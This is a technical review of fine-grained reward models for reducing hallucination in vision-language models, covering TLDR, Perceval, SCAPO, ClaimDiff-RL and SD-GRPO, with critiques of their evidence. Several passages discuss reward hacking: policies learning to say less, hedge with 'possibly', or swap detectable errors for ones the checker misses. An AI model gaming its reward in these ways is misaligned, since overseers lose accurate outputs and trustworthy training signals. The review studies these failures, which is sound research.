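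*TLDR* (Fu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) scores individual words. To create the training labels, a language model without access to the picture made a small change to an accurate caption, such as turning one duck into four. Another prompt checked that the meaning had changed in the intended way. The changed words were labelled "bad" and the others "good". The edits covered eight kinds of error, including positions, counts, attributes and text in the picture.

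The reward model applies the same linear layer to the hidden state of every token in the answer, which gives each token a probability of being good. The 3-billion-parameter version built on PaliGemma labeled 98.6% of tokens correctly, but more than 95% of tokens are good, so labeling every token good would also score above 95%. Its average precision on bad tokens, which measures how well its scores separate them from good ones, was only 41.3 out of 100. When any bad token makes a caption bad, the model judged 83.1% of captions correctly. A reward model trained on the same captions with one label per caption reached 81.1%, so word-level labels barely improved judgments of whole captions.

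Their main benefit was showing people where to look. Three annotators corrected captions in 32.8 seconds on average when the model highlighted suspicious words, compared with 110.7 seconds when they had only a verdict on the whole caption. But they worked on different captions in the two conditions, and Fu and colleagues didn't compare the quality of the corrections. An annotator who checks only the highlighted words will be fast but miss any errors the model missed. When people checked the model on captions from three other systems, its false-negative rate for sentences was between 8.7% and 10.5%.

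Fu and colleagues suggest using the word-level scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, but they didn't do so themselves. Scores used this way would need to locate errors more precisely. *HalluScope* (2026) describes detectors trained with GRPO and rewarded for finding every false span, locating it accurately and naming the type of error.

### Checking claims inside the reasoning

Models that reason before answering can also make false claims about the picture in their reasoning, which a check of the final answer may miss. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a reward model called Perceval to find these claims. It checks each claim about the image in writing, then lists the exact phrases that are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro created its training examples by marking errors in answers from an open vision-language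 model.

The policy still earns its main reward for a correct final answer, and GRPO turns this into an advantage $A$ for the whole response. Perceval's list then lowers the advantage of the false phrases:

$$A'_t = A - \alpha\,m_t\,|A|$$

Here $m_t$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to a phrase on the list and 0 otherwise. Min and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.1$, so a false phrase in a response with an advantage of 1.5 gets an advantage of 1.35. Training still makes the false phrase more likely, but reinforces it slightly less than the text around it. Since $\alpha$ can't exceed 1, this formula never discourages a false phrase in a response with an above-average reward.

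Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives ordinary GRPO, so comparing the two isolates the effect of $\alpha$. The table shows accuracy in percent for a policy with 3 billion parameters.

| $\alpha$ | V* (finding small objects) | RealWorldQA | MathVision | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 62.2 | 23.4 | 83.3 |
| 0.03 | 81.7 | 63.1 | 22.7 | 84.4 |
| 0.1 | 83.3 | 64.9 | 26.3 | 85.0 |
| 0.3 | 78.5 | 61.8 | 22.0 | 84.6 |

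V* has 191 questions, so the gain from 80.1% to 83.3% is six questions. Min and colleagues think a penalty of 0.3 does harm because a false phrase also contains harmless words, such as articles, which get the same penalty. Their explanation is plausible, but differences this small could also be due to chance. The better evidence that the penalty helps is that it improved results on seven of eight benchmarks at each model size (3 billion and 7 billion parameters), mostly by three points or less.

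They also argue that the policy didn't hack Perceval, because the share of responses with flagged errors fell at first and then leveled off instead of continuing to drop. This is weak evidence, since Perceval itself does the flagging. A policy could also reach a steady rate by replacing errors that Perceval detects with errors that it misses. To rule this out, people would have to check a sample of the responses that Perceval passed.

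### SCAPO and the shortcut of saying less

A policy can avoid false statements by making fewer statements. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GRPO-trained models learned this shortcut and introduces SCAPO, a method designed to prevent it.

SCAPO requires a record of what is in each training picture. Existing datasets usually list only some of the objects present, so an unlisted object may still be in the picture. Long and colleagues built a dataset called DOPA that marks each of 160 objects as present or absent in each of 5,000 photos. They chose the objects from the policy's own descriptions and collected 894 names for them. The open model Qwen3.6-27B then labeled all 800,000 combinations of photo and object.

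For each object, people checked 30 random photos. If they found an error, the researchers revised the instructions, labeled the photos again and drew a new sample, until a sample had no errors. This check is fairly loose, because a sample of 30 without errors is compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%. Almost half of the objects appear in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 photos, so a random sample would contain, on average, less than one photo of each of these objects. The check could therefore miss many photos where a rare object is wrongly labeled absent, and SCAPO would then penalize a true statement.

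During training, the policy describes a photo, and a program splits the description into subsentences and looks up the objects that each one names. The reward for a subsentence is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if it names any absent object} \\ -0.1 & \text{if it names none of the 160 objects} \\ +1 & \text{if it names a present object for the first time} \\ 0 & \text{if it only repeats objects already named} \end{cases}$$

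The first condition that applies determines the reward, so a true detail can't make up for an invented object in the same subsentence. In the earlier example, the dog under the yellow umbrella would get +1, the nearby water −1 and the people in the background +1, assuming the list includes these objects. Calling the umbrella blue wouldn't change the reward.

SCAPO uses each subsentence's reward directly as the advantage of every token in that subsentence. It needs no value model and doesn't compare answers within a group. It keeps PPO's clipping and a KL penalty. A later error can't lower the credit of an earlier true statement, but SCAPO ignores any effect that one subsentence has on the next.

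Long and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in this way and measured its hallucination rate, which is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the picture, and its coverage, which is the share of objects in the picture that the description mentions. Their caption score is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the hallucination rate, so a model can't score well by naming only a few safe objects. The table gives caption scores on AMBER, a hallucination benchmark, and on COCO photos with two sets of labels.

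| Training | AMBER | COCO, original labels | COCO, DOPA's 160 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 73.2 | 64.2 |
| DPO | 77.7 | 74.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO | 69.9 | 66.5 | 51.4 |
| SCAPO | 82.8 | 79.6 | 78.7 |

Almost all of SCAPO's gain on AMBER comes from coverage, which rose from 64.0% to 73.2%, while the hallucination rate went only from 4.9% to 4.8%. Because the descriptions mention more objects at nearly the same error rate, the average description contains about 12% more invented objects than before. The hallucination rate fell more on COCO photos with DOPA's labels, from 11.8% to 9.4%, and on MMHal-Bench, from 39.6% to 33.3%, though the MMHal-Bench drop is a difference of only six questions.

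In a test that splits detailed descriptions into single facts, the GRPO model's descriptions contained 31.7 facts on average, compared with 41.6 for the untrained model. SCAPO kept the number of facts about the same as the untrained model's.

On AMBER's yes/no questions, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 83.9% to 86.9% when it first described the picture and then answered with its description in view. SCAPO training added only another half point, bringing it to 87.4%. With Qwen3-VL as the policy, the gain in caption score was smaller, from 76.0 to 78.8.

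### How much of the gain comes from finer scoring

Long and colleagues trained GRPO on the same DOPA labels as SCAPO and with the same settings where possible. They say the two methods differ only in how they compute advantages. But GRPO needs a single score for the whole answer, and they don't give the formula for it. If that score only penalized invented objects, the obvious way to raise it would be to say less. SCAPO also rewards naming new objects and penalizes subsentences that name none, so we can't credit its 13-point lead over GRPO to finer scoring alone.

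In the same paper, Long and colleagues tested two other whole-answer rewards, and the results depended heavily on the formula. Rewarding a low hallucination rate cut that rate to 4%, but coverage collapsed. Rewarding the caption score raised coverage, but it also raised the hallucination rate to 17%. Scoring whole answers therefore leads a model to say less only if the score ignores what the answer leaves out. SCAPO still did better than both rewards because it raised coverage while keeping hallucination under control.

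Most of SCAPO's gain over the untrained model also depended on DOPA's labels, which cover more objects than COCO's original ones. With COCO's labels, SCAPO reached 66.1% coverage and a 4.6% hallucination rate on AMBER, which works out to a caption score of about 78.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes an experiment that separates finer checking from finer credit. The researchers trained a captioning model based on Qwen3-VL-32B with GRPO, using Gemini 3 Pro as the judge. When the judge gave each caption a score from 0 to 10, the captions became much shorter, with fewer hallucinations but more missing facts. In other runs, the judge compared the caption with a reference caption, listed every difference and checked each one against the picture. A formula then combined the errors into one score:

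$$R = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{E_A - E_B}{W D}$$

$E_A$ and $E_B$ are the total errors in the policy's caption and the reference, weighted by severity, $W$ is the weight of the most severe error, and $D$ is the number of differences. For example, if $D = 5$, $W = 3$, $E_A = 4$ and $E_B = 7$, the score is 0.6.

Models trained on this score kept writing long captions that left out few facts. Checking each claim separately was enough to stop them from avoiding mistakes by saying less, even though GRPO still gave every token in a caption the same advantage. The judge also had to count vague wording as an error when the picture was clear, because a model can also avoid mistakes by writing "possibly".

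The effect of finer credit by itself is clearest in Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SD-GRPO*. They had Qwen3-VL models describe three, five or seven pictures in one answer and scored each description by its similarity to a human-written one. Ordinary GRPO received the average of these scores. Their method, SD-GRPO, received the same scores separately and compared each description only with other descriptions of the same picture:

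$$A_{g,s} = \frac{r_{g,s} - \text{mean}_g(r_{g,s})}{\text{std}_g(r_{g,s})}$$

Here $r_{g,s}$ is the score of segment $s$ in answer $g$, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group of answers. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 on the first picture and 0.2 on the second, while another scores 0.2 and 0.8. Both average 0.5, so they give GRPO no training signal. SD-GRPO reinforces the good description in each answer and discourages the bad one.

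SD-GRPO scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than GRPO on these captions, with larger gains when there were more pictures. On questions about charts, it gained 1.0 to 2.3 points in models that reason before answering, but that is only about three to six of the 272 test questions. Giving credit to smaller parts of an answer therefore seems to help when everything else stays the same, though much less than one might infer from SCAPO's lead over GRPO. The benefit may be larger or smaller for ordinary descriptions, whose sentences don't correspond to separate pictures.

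### What the finer scores leave out

Most of these scores measure whether statements about the picture are true. Even the people who labeled data for M-HalDetect and RLHF-V were asked to find errors, not to choose the answer they preferred. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction for text, between detectors, which locate hallucinations, and reward models, which usually reflect preferences.

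Relevance, usefulness and tone often depend on the whole answer. If someone uploads a photo of a rash and asks whether to see a doctor, a list of correctly identified objects doesn't help. SCAPO would still give the list a higher reward and deduct 0.1 for a sentence of advice that names none of the 160 objects. Long and colleagues avoided this problem by training only on requests to describe a picture. The trained model did about as well as before on general benchmarks, but these benchmarks barely measure tone or whether people liked the answers.

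Counting errors also ignores differences in how serious they are. An invented pedestrian matters more than an invented cup if the user asks whether it is safe to keep driving. The severity weights in *ClaimDiff-RL* allow for such differences, but someone has to choose the weights. A labeler comparing two complete answers considers how much each error matters without using a formula.

Jing and Du plan to add reward models for soundness and fluency. Another option is to combine segment scores with an ordinary preference reward model. Kim and colleagues used a suitable formula for captions of scientific figures, whose parts depend on one another:

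$$A_s = \alpha\,a_s + (1-\alpha)\,A$$

Here $a_s$ is the advantage of segment $s$ and $A$ is the advantage of the whole answer. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the combination did better than either signal alone. But both signals measured similarity to a reference caption, so the experiment doesn't show how well the formula works when $A$ comes from human preferences.

Developers would need to choose $\alpha$ carefully. Suppose the preference model gives a description an advantage of 1.5 because labelers would like it, but one sentence is false and has a segment advantage of −1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the false sentence has a combined advantage of +0.25, so training makes it more likely. Its combined advantage is negative only when $\alpha$ is above 0.6. Developers could instead set a fixed negative advantage for any sentence that fails a reliable check, and use the preference model for the rest.

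Labelers could also work in two steps, first correcting the errors in two answers, perhaps with suspicious words highlighted, and then comparing the corrected versions. The corrections would train the segment scores, and the comparisons would train the preference model on relevance, tone and usefulness, with factual errors deciding fewer of the choices.
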